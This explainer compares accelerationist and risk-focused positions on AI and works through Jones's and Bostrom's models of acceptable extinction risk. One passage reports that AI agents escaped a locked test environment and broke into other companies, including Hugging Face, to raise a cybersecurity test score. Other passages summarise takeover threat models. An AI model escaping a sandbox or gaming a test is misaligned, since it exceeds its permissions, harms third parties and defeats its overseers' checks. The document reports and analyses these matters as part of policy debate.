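# Technological reward against technological risk: the accelerationist and the risk-focused view

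## The two positions and the exchange they describe

Accelerationism and the risk-focused view are opposing positions on how fast a society should develop powerful new technologies. Accelerationists hold that faster technological progress is the better policy on balance, and that restraint needs the stronger justification. The risk-focused view is that some technologies are dangerous enough to justify slowing them, attaching conditions to them or stopping them. Both sides tend to describe progress as an exchange in which society accepts some danger for some gain. People have argued this way about nuclear power and genetic engineering, and since about 2022 mostly about artificial intelligence (AI).

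A transformative technology is one that could change living conditions at least as much as industrialisation did. An existential risk is the chance of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. A war that killed millions would not meet this definition if the survivors rebuilt. Expected value is the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

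Suppose a cyclist can take a short cut to work along a rough track. On 95 mornings in 100 she saves ten minutes, and on the other five she gets a puncture and loses an hour. The expected value of the short cut is 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 60 = 6.5 minutes saved per trip, so she should take it if minutes are all she cares about. Her case is easy because she knows the odds and can do little to change them, and because she bears the losses as well as getting the gains. She can also go back to the old road, and a puncture doesn't stop her riding the next day. A technology that could transform or end human life meets few, if any, of these conditions.

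### The accelerationist claims

The word "accelerationism" is older than the present movement. In philosophy it refers to the idea, which the British philosopher Nick Land developed in the 1990s, that people should speed up the processes of capitalism and technology instead of resisting them. Left-wing writers later adopted the word, hoping to push capitalism past its limits.

Effective accelerationism, or "e/acc", began on Twitter in May 2022, when the pseudonymous user Beff Jezos announced it. According to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*, the first replies mixed approval, criticism and puzzlement. The movement was from the beginning a reaction to the risk-focused view. Its name is a deliberately mocking play on effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways of doing good and has long supported work on AI safety. In an audio conversation from March 2023, transcribed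 as *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023), Jezos recalled that he and his friends had bonded over ridiculing effective altruists, AI safety and what he called the "hallmonitor complex", meaning people who want to control how others live and who, in his view, hold civilisation back.

Two months after the first announcement, Jezos and bayeslord (2022) set out e/acc's theoretical basis in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, calling it a physics-first view. They start from the physicist Jeremy England's work on "dissipative adaptation", a process in which matter takes in energy from its surroundings and rearranges itself in ways that capture more energy and sustain the arrangement. They say life emerged from this process. Their aim is to advance civilisation, but it is not obvious how that goal follows from the theory, since a physical tendency does not establish what people should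 want. Sympathisers can support e/acc without the physics. The blog post *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good* describes e/acc as a continuation of the extropian mailing lists, where an earlier generation of libertarian technology enthusiasts discussed biotechnology, mind uploading and the settlement of space.

The best-known statement of the accelerationist case is *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (Andreessen, 2023), by Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. He argues that everything good follows from growth, and that a society that stops growing slides into zero-sum conflict and finally collapses. In his account, growth can come from more people, more natural resources or better technology, but only technology can last as a source, because developed societies are losing population and resources run into limits. He holds that markets guide technological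 development, because inventors learn from prices where demand lies and no central planner could gather the same information. To show who benefits, he cites the economist William Nordhaus's estimate that the creators of a technology keep about 2% of the economic value it produces, while the other 98% goes to the rest of society. This argument addresses how makers and users divide the gains from a technology but leaves out anyone it harms.

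Andreessen defines accelerationism as "the conscious and deliberate propulsion of technological development". He expects AI to prevent many common causes of death, from car crashes to pandemics, and concludes that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives". He calls deaths that a blocked AI would have prevented "a form of murder". He therefore treats delay as a harm for which its advocates are responsible.

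Yet Andreessen acknowledges in the manifesto that technology creates problems. He writes that more technology can solve any material problem, "whether created by nature or by technology". He believes in "not Utopia, but also not Apocalypse", and he describes change as something that happens at the margin, where people can test ideas and improve things as they go. His firm was still circulating the argument in January 2026, when it reposted a conversation about it, Horowitz and Andreessen's *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz* (2023).

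Opponents have accused e/acc of not caring whether machines replace humanity. One commenter under *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists*, a LessWrong post, calls that a smear. The commenter says Jezos does not expect AI to kill everyone and thinks a world with less consciousness would be worth less. On this reading, the two sides differ mainly over whether markets alone will push AI towards what people want. One forum comment is weak evidence about a movement, but this reading does fit Andreessen's emphasis on markets.

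One milder version of the accelerationist view, most of which someone worried about AI could accept, appears in *Build AI for a Better Future*, an open letter from the investment firm SV Angel. The letter calls on everyone to build and use AI, and compares its likely effect to that of the printing press, electricity and the internet. It also says that AI will have both good and bad effects, and that human action will shape the balance.

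### The risk-focused claims

At the far end of the risk-focused range stand Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in California. The title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is also its thesis. "It" is artificial superintelligence, an AI that surpasses human beings at practically every mental task. The reasoning goes roughly as follows:

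- Companies try to build systems that pursue goals, because such systems are commercially useful.
- Developers train these systems instead of designing them piece by piece, so they cannot choose the goals that result.
- Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and more control, so a superintelligence would seek both.
- People would be in the way, or would depend on resources that the system puts to another use, and they would lose the contest.

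Competition makes each developer hurry, so Yudkowsky and Soares want an international halt. They think the reward is real. Soares says AI could cure ageing, and argues only that wiping people out would be much easier.

A larger and more cautious group signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter of 28 July 2026 from employees of the leading AI companies. The letter had 1,134 signatures at its launch, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI down*, and more than 1,200 a day later, according to Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026). A week before the letter, OpenAI had disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and broken into at least two other companies, including the AI platform Hugging Face. The agents did this to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test, according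 to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

The signatories say that AI could help create a "dramatically better future", but that this is not guaranteed. They say the leading companies think they may be close to automating AI research. If the companies succeed, capabilities could grow faster than people's ability to understand or control the systems. Society might then need to slow development to gain time, but each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and the tools for slowing down together do not exist. The signatories therefore ask the US government to support an international effort to develop such tools, but they do not ask anyone to slow down now.

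That restraint brought together people who agree on little else. Mowshowitz collected their statements in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. Dean Ball of OpenAI does not know whether a slowdown will ever be necessary, but thinks it negligent to have no plan for one. His colleague Leo Gao describes a deadly race that humanity can survive only by coordinating. A third OpenAI employee, who posts as viemccoy, reassured accelerationist followers that the aim was still to eliminate death and disease and that no pause should last forever. The signatories were a small part of the workforce, though they included OpenAI's chief scientist and Anthropic's chief executive. A tally that Mowshowitz reproduces, with staff numbers from LinkedIn, puts the signatories at 9.8% of Anthropic's employees, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's, which is weak evidence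 of what the other employees think.

Soares went through the letter clause by clause and found it too soft. In his account, experts disagree over whether AI has a 2–20% or a 90%-plus chance of destroying civilisation, though he cites no survey for these ranges. If engineers disagreed like that about a bridge, he argued, the authorities would close it at once. He also objected to the phrase "to realize AI's potential" because it assumes that AI is a good thing that needs some extra care. Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI and shares much of Soares's worry, thought the letter had to be vague to get so many signatures and that the tradeoff was worthwhile.

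Dario Amodei, the Anthropic chief executive who had signed the letter, went further in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he predicts that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and mentions that his father died of an illness that became curable a few years later. But he calls it reckless to build the technology too fast. Two developments changed his mind about the pace. The first is that AI has begun to help build the next generation of AI, known as recursive self-improvement, which he thinks has drastically sped up progress since about the summer of 2026. The second is the Hugging Face attack. He worries that within six to twelve months, a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

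Amodei's plan has three steps. Outside evaluators get employee-like access to each company, companies in democratic countries coordinate on safety standards and the rate of progress, and governments then seek agreement with authoritarian states. Training would continue throughout. He says he saw little sense in the 2023 proposal to pause AI because the models of that time were too weak for anyone to learn much from them about dangerous AI, so the extra time would have been of no use. He believes that with current models, an extra year or two of work could greatly reduce the danger.

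None of this makes Amodei a pessimist about the technology. In an earlier essay, *Machines of Loving Grace*, he rejected the label "doomer" and described the risks as the only thing between humanity and "a fundamentally positive future".

The replies did not follow the usual division between accelerationists and the risk-focused. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, whom Axios describes as a leading proponent of AI acceleration, had already said in July that the world might have to pace AI to give society time to harden itself. He now promised to admit outside evaluators too. The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* reports support from Elon Musk and from Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Satya Nadella of Microsoft backed the evaluators as well, but he also wanted the benefits of AI to spread faster and warned against control by a handful of companies. The investor David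 Sacks questioned Amodei's motives. Governments were less receptive. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump refused a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins", and that China's *Global Times* saw it as a plan to hold China back.

In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing. Amodei still considers a pause neither feasible nor desirable. More important for the idea of an exchange, he rejects the view that AI is a throw of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed probability of disaster. He thinks the risk depends on how people build AI and how societies govern it, and that the right choices can make it very small.

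Mowshowitz replied on 2 December. He agrees with much of the proposed legislation and grants that safeguards solve most of the problems of today's systems. But in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), he complains that Amodei asserts the central point without arguing for it. He argues that even if careful work can make present systems safe, this does not show that it can make superintelligence safe. If Anthropic's best practice falls far short, he thinks encouraging other firms to copy it while everyone races ahead is a bad trade-off.

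Several other positions fall between Amodei's and MIRI's. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, whose stated focus is minimising existential risk, suggests starting with domestic limits on when companies may develop AI above a given level of capability, and extending them abroad later. It follows *AI 2040: Plan A*, a recent proposal by the same writers for an international effort to pace AI. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, treats two practical questions as the hard ones: whether restraint is feasible, especially between countries, and whether the forms it would actually take are desirable.

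### Critics of both camps

Some critics think both sides focus on the wrong issues. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares three manifesto-style texts: MIRI's *The Problem*, Andreessen's manifesto and the research philosophy of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which represents scholars who prioritise present harms such as surveillance, exploited labour and racial bias. The paper examines what future each text envisions, who wins and loses in it, what role science plays, and how much power humans keep.

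MIRI's writers put survival first and want a global "off switch", while Andreessen puts growth first and sees regulators as obstacles. DAIR's researchers want community needs, rather than market demand, to direct technology, and they treat refusing to build as a legitimate choice. In their view, talk of extinction and abundance distracts from the question of who holds power.

Oldenburg and Papyshev conclude that all three texts share a determinism: each presents the future as fixed unless people adopt that group's remedy. The word may be too strong. A forecast of disaster unless governments act is conditional, and proposing an off switch assumes that someone can still use it. The narrower finding, that each text allows only one remedy, holds up better. One text per camp also cannot show the range of views within it, and Oldenburg and Papyshev call their study a snapshot. They recommend judging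 policies by observable results. That works better for bias and surveillance, which leave evidence, than for an event that would leave no one alive to study it.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026), a longtime critic of technology executives' manifestos, accepts that there is a race and agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives make the dangers worse. But he notes that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. He argues that nothing about the future of AI is inevitable, because regulation shapes what markets reward, and that the industry should not regulate itself.

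### Three questions in one dispute

People who agree about the dangers of a technology can still disagree about policy, because the dispute contains three questions that have separate answers.

A cyclist who accepts a known chance of a puncture for a quicker ride is exchanging risk for reward, but AI may not offer such an exchange. If Amodei is right, builders of AI can reduce the risk without giving up the benefits, and the choice is largely about how to build it. If Soares is right, nobody would survive to enjoy the benefits. DAIR's researchers raise the separate problem that one group may get the benefits while another bears the harm.

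Whether the exchange is worth making depends on the probabilities and sizes of the gain and loss, and on what would happen without the technology. Andreessen and Amodei both take into account the people who will die of diseases that AI might cure. But they recommend different speeds of development, because Amodei thinks a catastrophe is possible and that extra time would make it less likely.

The burden of proof determines which side loses when the evidence is insufficient. Andreessen places it on those who would slow AI down, while Soares, in his bridge analogy, places it on those who would open the bridge to traffic. Supporters of the proactionary and precautionary principles have had the same dispute about other technologies. *Pacing the Frontier* leaves the question open. It asks for the means to slow down, without claiming that the evidence already justifies using them.

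## Putting reward and risk on one scale

To compare a gain with a catastrophe, someone has to measure both in one unit and weight each by its probability. Let B be the gain if a technology turns out well and L the loss if it ends in catastrophe, with what would happen without the technology as the baseline for both. If p is the probability of catastrophe, going ahead has an expected value of (1 − p) × B − p × L. Setting this to zero and solving for p gives the break-even risk:

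p* = B / (B + L)

Going ahead has the higher expected value when p is below the break-even risk, p*, and holding back does when p is above it. For the cyclist on the rough track, the break-even risk is 10/70, or about 14%, well above her 5% chance of a puncture. If the loss were 99 times as large as the gain, the break-even risk would be 1%.

People can state a break-even risk without calculating one. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist then working on safety at OpenAI, did so in *Should GPT exist?* (2023). He defined a person's "Faust parameter" as the highest probability of existential catastrophe they would accept so that everyone could learn the answers to humanity's greatest questions, and said his own might be as high as 0.02. By the formula, he values what a catastrophe would destroy at least 49 times as much as those answers.

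Some readers took Aaronson's 2% as his estimate of the danger from AI. In a follow-up post, *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, he replied that he had never said so, but he put the chance that the race to build generative AI would play a central causal role in human extinction at also around 2%. He put the chance that it would play such a role in saving humanity at about the same or higher. A Faust parameter depends on what someone values, and an estimate of the danger depends on what they expect to happen, so two people can share a Faust parameter and still disagree about AI. One commenter under the original post took Aaronson's Faust parameter of 0.02 as given, but thought nobody could reasonably put the actual danger below about 30%.

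The formula assumes a single decision-maker who receives the gain, bears the loss and knows the probability, p. Someone who is unsure of p but finds 1% and 19% equally likely can still use the average, 10%. But Soares described experts whose estimates run from 2% to above 90%, and the formula provides no way to choose among them. B and L also need a common unit. The cyclist can measure both in minutes, but for AI someone has to say how much extra income would make up for a given chance that everyone dies.

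### How long to run the AI

Charles Jones, a growth economist at Stanford, gives a way to put reward and risk on one scale in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023). He imagines a social planner, meaning a single decision-maker who adds up everyone's welfare. The planner can switch on an advanced AI for T years. While it is on, consumption per person grows at a rate g, and everyone dies with probability δ each year. After T years, consumption has risen from c₀ to c₀e^(gT), and the probability that humanity has survived is e^(−δT).

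To simplify the calculation, Jones assumes that humanity faces the whole risk as soon as the planner chooses T, and that the survivors then consume the same amount every year forever. Being dead has a utility of zero. The planner chooses the T that maximizes e^(−δT) × u(c₀e^(gT)), where u(c) is the utility of a year at consumption c.

Consider one more year of running the AI. It costs a probability δ of losing u(c). It also raises consumption by a fraction g, which is worth g × c × u′(c), where u′(c) is the utility of a little extra consumption. The planner should continue while the gain is at least as large as the cost, and stop when they are equal. Dividing both by c × u′(c) gives the rule

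v(c*) = g/δ, where v(c) = u(c) / (u′(c) × c).

Here v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Population size and the planner's discount rate cancel out because they scale the gain and the loss equally.

Jones estimates v from the value economists put on a life in the United States, about $10 million for a 40-year-old with 40 years left, or $250,000 per year of life. Dividing that by average consumption of around $40,000 a year gives a v of about 6. Such valuations come from choices about small risks. A person who would pay $1,000 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying values their life at $10 million in this sense. Using the same number for the death of everyone extrapolates far beyond those choices, and the rest of the model depends on that extrapolation.

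If g is 10% a year and δ is 1%, then g/δ is 10. Since v starts at 6, the planner runs the AI until people are rich enough for v to reach 10. How long that takes depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value.

With logarithmic utility, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility, however rich people already are. If today's consumption is set to 1, v(c) is 6 + log c. It reaches 10 when log c is 4, so consumption must rise by a factor of e⁴, or about 55. At 10% growth this takes 40 years. The chance of surviving those 40 years is e^(−0.4), or 67%, so the planner accepts a one-in-three chance of human extinction. For comparison, Jones notes that US income per person has risen about 18-fold since 1870, and that American living standards are roughly 50 times those of the poorest countries.

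Economists measure the curvature of utility with the coefficient of relative risk aversion, γ. Logarithmic utility has γ = 1, and a higher γ means that extra consumption loses its value faster. With γ = 2 and Jones's other numbers, utility is 7 − 1/c. Doubling today's consumption adds 1/2 to utility, doubling it again adds 1/4, and utility never passes 7. The value of a year of life becomes 7c − 1, which reaches 10 when consumption has risen by only 57%. The planner switches the AI off after 4.5 years, having accepted a 4% risk. With γ = 3, the AI stays on for 2.4 years and the risk is 2%.

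If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, g/δ falls to 5. That is below today's v of 6, so the planner never switches the AI on, whatever the value of γ. With logarithmic utility, the planner runs the AI for 40 years at a yearly risk of 1%, for about 7 years at 1.5%, and not at all from about 1.7% upwards.

Jones calls his two values for δ "completely made up", so the 40 years are an illustration, not a recommendation. The result's strong dependence on δ still matters, because experts disagree about the danger by much more than a factor of two. Jones also thinks the worlds in which AI raises living standards most are those in which it is most likely to threaten humanity, so a high g can't be freely combined with a low δ.

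Over the 40 years, utility rises from 6 to 10, so B is 4 and L is 6, and the break-even risk for the whole period is 40%. The planner stops at a lower risk, about one in three, because by then the gain from another year of growth no longer exceeds the expected loss from another year of risk.

The assumption of a single decision-maker also matters. With γ = 2, everyone following the rule would stop the AI at the same level of consumption, about $63,000 a year. Someone who consumes half the American average would want to run the AI for more than 11 years to reach that level, while someone who consumes twice the average would never switch it on. Jones expects people in poor countries to accept more risk for this reason. In *At what point do we decide AI’s risks outweigh its promise?*, an article from his Stanford institute, SIEPR, he adds that the entrepreneurs who design AI may tolerate more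 risk than the average person.

For the very poorest people, though, the formula gives an implausible result. With γ = 2, the value of a year of life is negative below about $5,700 of annual consumption, which would mean that such lives are worse than death. Jones's qualitative point about poor countries is plausible, but his numbers for Americans do not apply there.

### A single choice, with longer lives

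In his richer model, Jones gives the planner one choice, to adopt AI for good or never to use it. Adoption brings a one-time probability δ that everyone dies immediately. If humanity survives, consumption grows faster, and people may also live longer. The planner adds up the utility of everyone alive at each date and discounts it, giving it less weight the later it comes. Let U₀ be the total without AI and U₁ the total with AI if humanity survives. Adoption is better when (1 − δ) × U₁ is greater than U₀, so the highest acceptable risk is

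δ* = 1 − U₀/U₁.

This is the earlier break-even formula with L = U₀ and B = U₁ − U₀. *Chad Jones paper modeling AI and x risk vs growth*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares it to calculating Aaronson's Faust parameter from assumptions about utility and the benefits of AI.

Without AI, Jones assumes that consumption grows by 2% a year and that 1% of people die each year, which means a life expectancy of 100. With AI, consumption either grows by 10% a year or becomes infinite at once, an extreme case that he calls a singularity. Mortality either stays the same or falls by half, which would let people live to 200 on average. His cutoffs are:

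| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, mortality halved | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, mortality halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

For γ = 2, infinite consumption raises the cutoff only from 4.9% to 7.1% because utility has a ceiling. A year of life today has a utility of 6, and no amount of consumption can lift it above 7. If the economy would otherwise never grow again, infinite wealth would add 1 to that 6, and the break-even risk would be 1/7, or 14%. But in Jones's model, ordinary growth of 2% a year would deliver half of that gain without AI, which halves the cutoff to 7.1%.

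When γ is 1 or less, utility has no ceiling, and infinite consumption would be worth any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds this unappealing and takes it as a reason to prefer a higher γ. In *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model*, the pseudonymous blogger harsimony (2024) says that researchers measure γ in people at around 1.5, but gives no source. With that value, Jones's formula gives a cutoff of about 10% for fast growth alone, so a fairly small disagreement about γ can double the acceptable risk.

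In *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*, a forum post that explains and extends Jones's work, Houlden passes on the economist Philip Trammell's objection that new products may raise the ceiling on utility over time. A person with unlimited money today can buy medicines and devices that no one could have bought a thousand years ago. If AI raised the ceiling from 7 to 8, the cutoff for infinite consumption with γ = 2 would go from 7.1% to about 19%. Bounded utility makes the planner cautious about taking risks for wealth, but how cautious depends on the height of the ceiling, which nobody has observed.

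Longer lives change the result much more. Jones says mortality and existential risk are "in the same units" because both concern whether people are alive, and extra years do not lose value the way extra consumption does. His planner discounts the future by 1% a year, and mortality takes away another 1%. A flow of utility that shrinks by 2% a year is worth 1/0.02, or 50, years at its full level. If mortality falls to 0.5%, the flow shrinks by only 1.5% a year and is worth about 67 such years. Risking 50 years to gain 17 therefore breaks even at an existential risk of 25%.

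Faster growth raises the cutoff only slightly. If AI halved mortality without raising growth, Jones's formula would give a cutoff of 25.8% for γ = 2, compared with 29% if growth also rose to 10%. So for anyone whose utility has a ceiling, the accelerationist case is much stronger when it rests on medicine than on wealth. Andreessen's warning that delay leads to deaths is a better argument than his praise of growth, provided that AI would extend lives and that people could not get the same medicine more safely. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), assumes far longer lives and reaches a threshold of 97%.

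### Giving the future more weight

If AI brings only wealth, a planner who discounts the future less will accept less risk, because later generations count for more. Jones lowers his net discount rate from 1% to −0.45% a year. The rate can be negative because it subtracts births, so a growing population can outweigh the discounting. The cutoff, which is the highest risk the planner would accept for infinite consumption, then falls from 7.1% to 3.1% with γ = 2, and from 2.6% to 0.9% with γ = 3. It approaches zero as the effective discount rate does. At that point the planner would be risking an endless future to make the people in it richer, and Houlden points out that ordinary growth would make later generations wealthy anyway.

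If AI halves mortality, the lower discount rate has the opposite effect and raises the cutoffs to about 91%. At that rate, the flow of utility shrinks by 0.55% a year without AI and by 0.05% with it. The future with AI is therefore worth roughly 11 times as much, so the planner would accept a 10-in-11 risk of extinction to get it.

The 91% figure isn't very reliable because Jones holds the birth rate constant. Lower mortality then makes the population grow faster forever, and much of the gain consists of additional people. He therefore tries a simpler case in which the same number of people are born each year and nobody discounts the future. In that case, doubling life expectancy doubles the population, and the cutoff is 50%.

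His later work gives a lower figure still. In slides from October 2025, *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, he summarises the article, which was published as *The AI Dilemma* (Jones 2024). He says people with γ = 3 would accept a 25% risk to halve mortality, even if the social discount rate falls to zero. Houlden describes a version of the model in which individuals discount their own future at one rate and society discounts later generations at another. This distinction, which the 2023 paper lacks, probably explains why the 91% figure no longer appears.

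In the slides, Jones repeats the 33% cutoff for logarithmic utility but gives "2% or less" for γ of 2 or 3. The 2023 paper gives 4.9% for γ = 2. He does not explain the difference, and he may have revised the model or rounded loosely. Until the reason is known, the 4.9% is best treated as a result of the 2023 working paper, the source of all the cutoffs in the table. In both the slides and the paper, the acceptable risk is a few per cent or less for wealth alone and about a quarter for wealth with much longer lives. In the slides, Jones also uses the $10 million value of life to argue for spending far more on reducing the risk.

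### Changing the assumptions

Houlden changes two assumptions that favour using the AI. One is that the economy grows only while the AI is on, which forces the planner in Jones's simple model to choose between AI and stagnation. Houlden instead lets the economy grow by 2% a year after the AI is turned off. With almost logarithmic utility, 10% growth under AI and a yearly risk of 1%, the best length of time to run the AI falls from 37 years to 15. By the survival formula, this lowers the total risk the planner accepts from about 31% to 14%. In another case the planner no longer uses AI at all. This change matters less when AI brings growth of 30% a year, because ordinary growth is then a poor substitute.

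The other change concerns safety work, which Jones acknowledges he leaves out. He also acknowledges that it may be best to delay AI until no one can lower the risk any further. Houlden models a six-month pause that reduces the yearly risk from 1% to either 0.95% or 0.9%, with 30% growth once the AI is running. The pause makes society better off only if extra consumption keeps much of its value and either the discount rate is low or the pause reduces risk by the larger amount. At best, it raises the discounted value of the future by 3.27%. When these conditions aren't met, it lowers that value, by around 0.4% in some cases, because people have to wait for the benefits.

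These results depend mostly on Houlden's assumption about how much safer a six-month pause would make AI. He notes that a pause makes AI safer only if people use it for safety work. If Amodei is right that another year or two could greatly reduce the danger, a pause would look far better than it does here.

Houlden also calculated the best length for a pause if the yearly risk falls steadily for as long as the pause lasts. His original results included pauses of 5 and 13 years, and in many cases no pause at all. In August 2025 he added a correction, because his code had settled on choices that were better than similar ones but not the best overall. With the new code, a pause is worthwhile in cases where the old table had none. His original conclusion that a pause is worthwhile only if risk falls rapidly and either returns to consumption diminish slowly or the discount rate is low is therefore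 unreliable.

Houlden shows that if a planner adds up everyone's utility and AI makes the population grow, the growth rate subtracts from the yearly risk. With a risk of 1% a year and population growth of 0.5%, the planner acts as if the risk were 0.5%. With population growth of 1% or more, running the AI for another year is never a mistake by this standard, even though each year could be humanity's last. Many people would take this as an objection to adding up utility this way.

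Harsimony tries to make the planner more cautious about population. When AI raises population growth from 1% to 2% a year, the acceptable risk is 52% if the planner simply adds people up, 36% if each doubling of the population counts equally, and 8% if additional people count for even less. The 36% is doubtful because harsimony derives it by setting today's population to 1, whose logarithm is 0, which gives the people alive now no more value than an empty world. Still, the range from 8% to 52% shows how much the acceptable risk depends on the value of additional people, which economic data can't determine.

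Harsimony also warns against using such cutoffs more than once. A society that takes a 4.9% risk of extinction ten times has about a 60% chance of surviving all ten. If it takes a 29% risk ten times, its chance is about 3%. Each gamble breaks even when taken alone, but a society that keeps taking them at the same level of risk will almost certainly destroy itself. Jones's cutoffs are for a single choice, while AI companies make a new choice with each generation of models.

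Jones's planner treats a 10% chance of human extinction as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of the population, because each person has a 10% chance of dying either way. This assumption, which Jones himself points out, may matter most. Many people think extinction is worse, since it would leave no survivors to rebuild and have children. Jones accepts that this could justify lower cutoffs, but he does not calculate them.

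The break-even formula can be used to estimate the effect roughly. If someone thinks extinction is ten times as bad as the planner does, L is ten times as large. With γ = 2, the cutoff for fast growth alone then falls from 4.9% to about 0.5%, and the cutoff with halved mortality falls from 29% to about 4%.

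## What happens if nothing is built, and whose interests count

The break-even formula measures gains and losses from a baseline, which is what would happen without the technology. Suppose a treatment kills one patient in ten and lets the other nine live for another 30 years. A patient with one year left should probably take it. A healthy person who expects to live 30 more years without it should refuse, because they would take the same risk for no gain.

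In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom argues that a world without AI is dangerous too, whereas people who warn of a 10% risk from AI often compare it with a world that would otherwise go on much as before. He notes that disease, ageing and other causes kill 170,000 people a day. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that everyone dies if anyone builds superintelligence, and he replies that everyone also dies if nobody builds it. He also thinks humanity faces some existential risk without AI, and that this risk will probably grow as other powerful technologies appear.

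His answer is true of each person alive today but not of humanity, which can continue for as long as people have children. The average person has about 40 years left, while the species might have millions. Much of the disagreement about acceptable risk comes from people using different baselines.

### Russian roulette and risky surgery

Some writers compare building superintelligence to Russian roulette. With one bullet in six chambers, a player has a 17% chance of dying, and playing is foolish because the player gains almost nothing and could put the gun down and live. Bostrom prefers the analogy of a patient with severe heart disease who is considering bypass surgery. Without the operation, the patient has perhaps a few months to live, and the danger grows each day. The operation could kill the patient immediately, but if it works, it adds many years of better health. Such a patient could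 sensibly accept a 17% risk.

The surgery analogy fits someone old or gravely ill whom only superintelligence could save. It fits a healthy 20-year-old less well, because they can wait decades for safer AI or other medical advances. It fits humanity as a whole badly, because the species faces no known threat that will kill it within months. It would fit better if a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic were likely to end humanity soon and superintelligence would reduce those dangers.

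Surgeons also know from earlier patients how often an operation fails, but nobody has such a record for superintelligence. A heart patient decides about one life, usually their own, whereas the developers of superintelligence would be deciding for everyone. The roulette analogy is also flawed, because it leaves out the diseases that AI might cure.

### Forty years against 1,400

Bostrom's simplest model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. He assumes that without it the average person has 40 years left, which is roughly the global life expectancy at birth (73) minus the median age of the world's population (a little over 30). He assumes that with it, medicine could hold everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy person in their early twenties in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. At that constant risk, people would live about 1,400 more years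 on average (1/0.0007).

If x is the probability that the launch kills everyone immediately, launching raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40.

This is true whenever x is below about 97%. In the break-even formula, the gain B is 1,360 years and the loss L is 40 years.

The general version also covers the quality of life. Let m₀ be the yearly risk of death without superintelligence and m₁ the risk after a successful launch, and let q₀ and q₁ be the quality of a year of life in each case. Since life expectancy at a constant risk m is 1/m, launching is better when

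x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁) / (q₁ × m₀).

If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, perhaps because it could not stop ageing, the threshold would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%. Bostrom calls the 1,400-year figure conservative, because superintelligence might also prevent accidents and infections. But he also assumes that everyone would get the longer life, that no other research could provide it, and that a year of life in the distant future counts as much as next year, all of which favour launching. The first two rows of this table are Bostrom's cases, and the others apply his reasoning to different assumptions.

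| Assumption | Break-even risk |
|---|---|
| 40 years without superintelligence, 1,400 with it | 97% |
| Superintelligence adds only 20 years | 33% |
| It adds only 20 years, but life is twice as good | 67% |
| 1,400 years, with future years discounted by 3% a year | 44% |
| 1,400 years, with an even chance of getting them without superintelligence | 49% |
| Only 1% of people get 1,400 years, and the rest still get 40 | 25% |

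With the 3% discount, 40 expected years are worth about 18 undiscounted years and 1,400 are worth about 33, so most of the extra life adds little value. The 50% chance of living for 1,400 years without superintelligence is only an illustration. Bostrom acknowledges that an anti-ageing breakthrough from weaker AI or ordinary research could make a much longer wait worthwhile, but he does not estimate how likely such a breakthrough is.

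Bostrom also notes that few people would accept a coin flip that would either double their remaining lifespan or kill them immediately. By his simple formula, that bet breaks even. People who refuse it seem to value additional years less when they already expect many. In later models, Bostrom uses a curve from health economics in which the value of a life rises with its length to the power of 0.74. If future years are not discounted, doubling a lifespan is then worth a risk of death of up to 40%, and going from 40 years to 1,400 is worth a risk of up to 93%. Anyone who finds these risks absurd needs a curve that flattens much faster or has to count something besides length of life.

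The 97% figure drew objections when Bostrom posted the paper on an online forum. One reader compared a 97% chance that everyone dies with a deal in which 97% of people, or nearly eight billion, certainly die so that the rest can live for 1,400 years. Bostrom's model, like Jones's, gives the same result for both, since he says in a footnote that the probability of doom can also stand for the expected fraction of the population that dies. The reader thought almost everyone would find the mass killing horrible, and considered the gamble even worse because it would probably leave no survivors.

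Bostrom replied that the model shows only when launching raises life expectancy, not that a 97% risk is acceptable. He added that killing people by lottery may be morally different from allowing technology to progress, even if the expected number of deaths is the same. He is right about the model, but his distinction between killing and allowing is less convincing at such high risks, because launching a system that will probably kill everyone is more than allowing progress.

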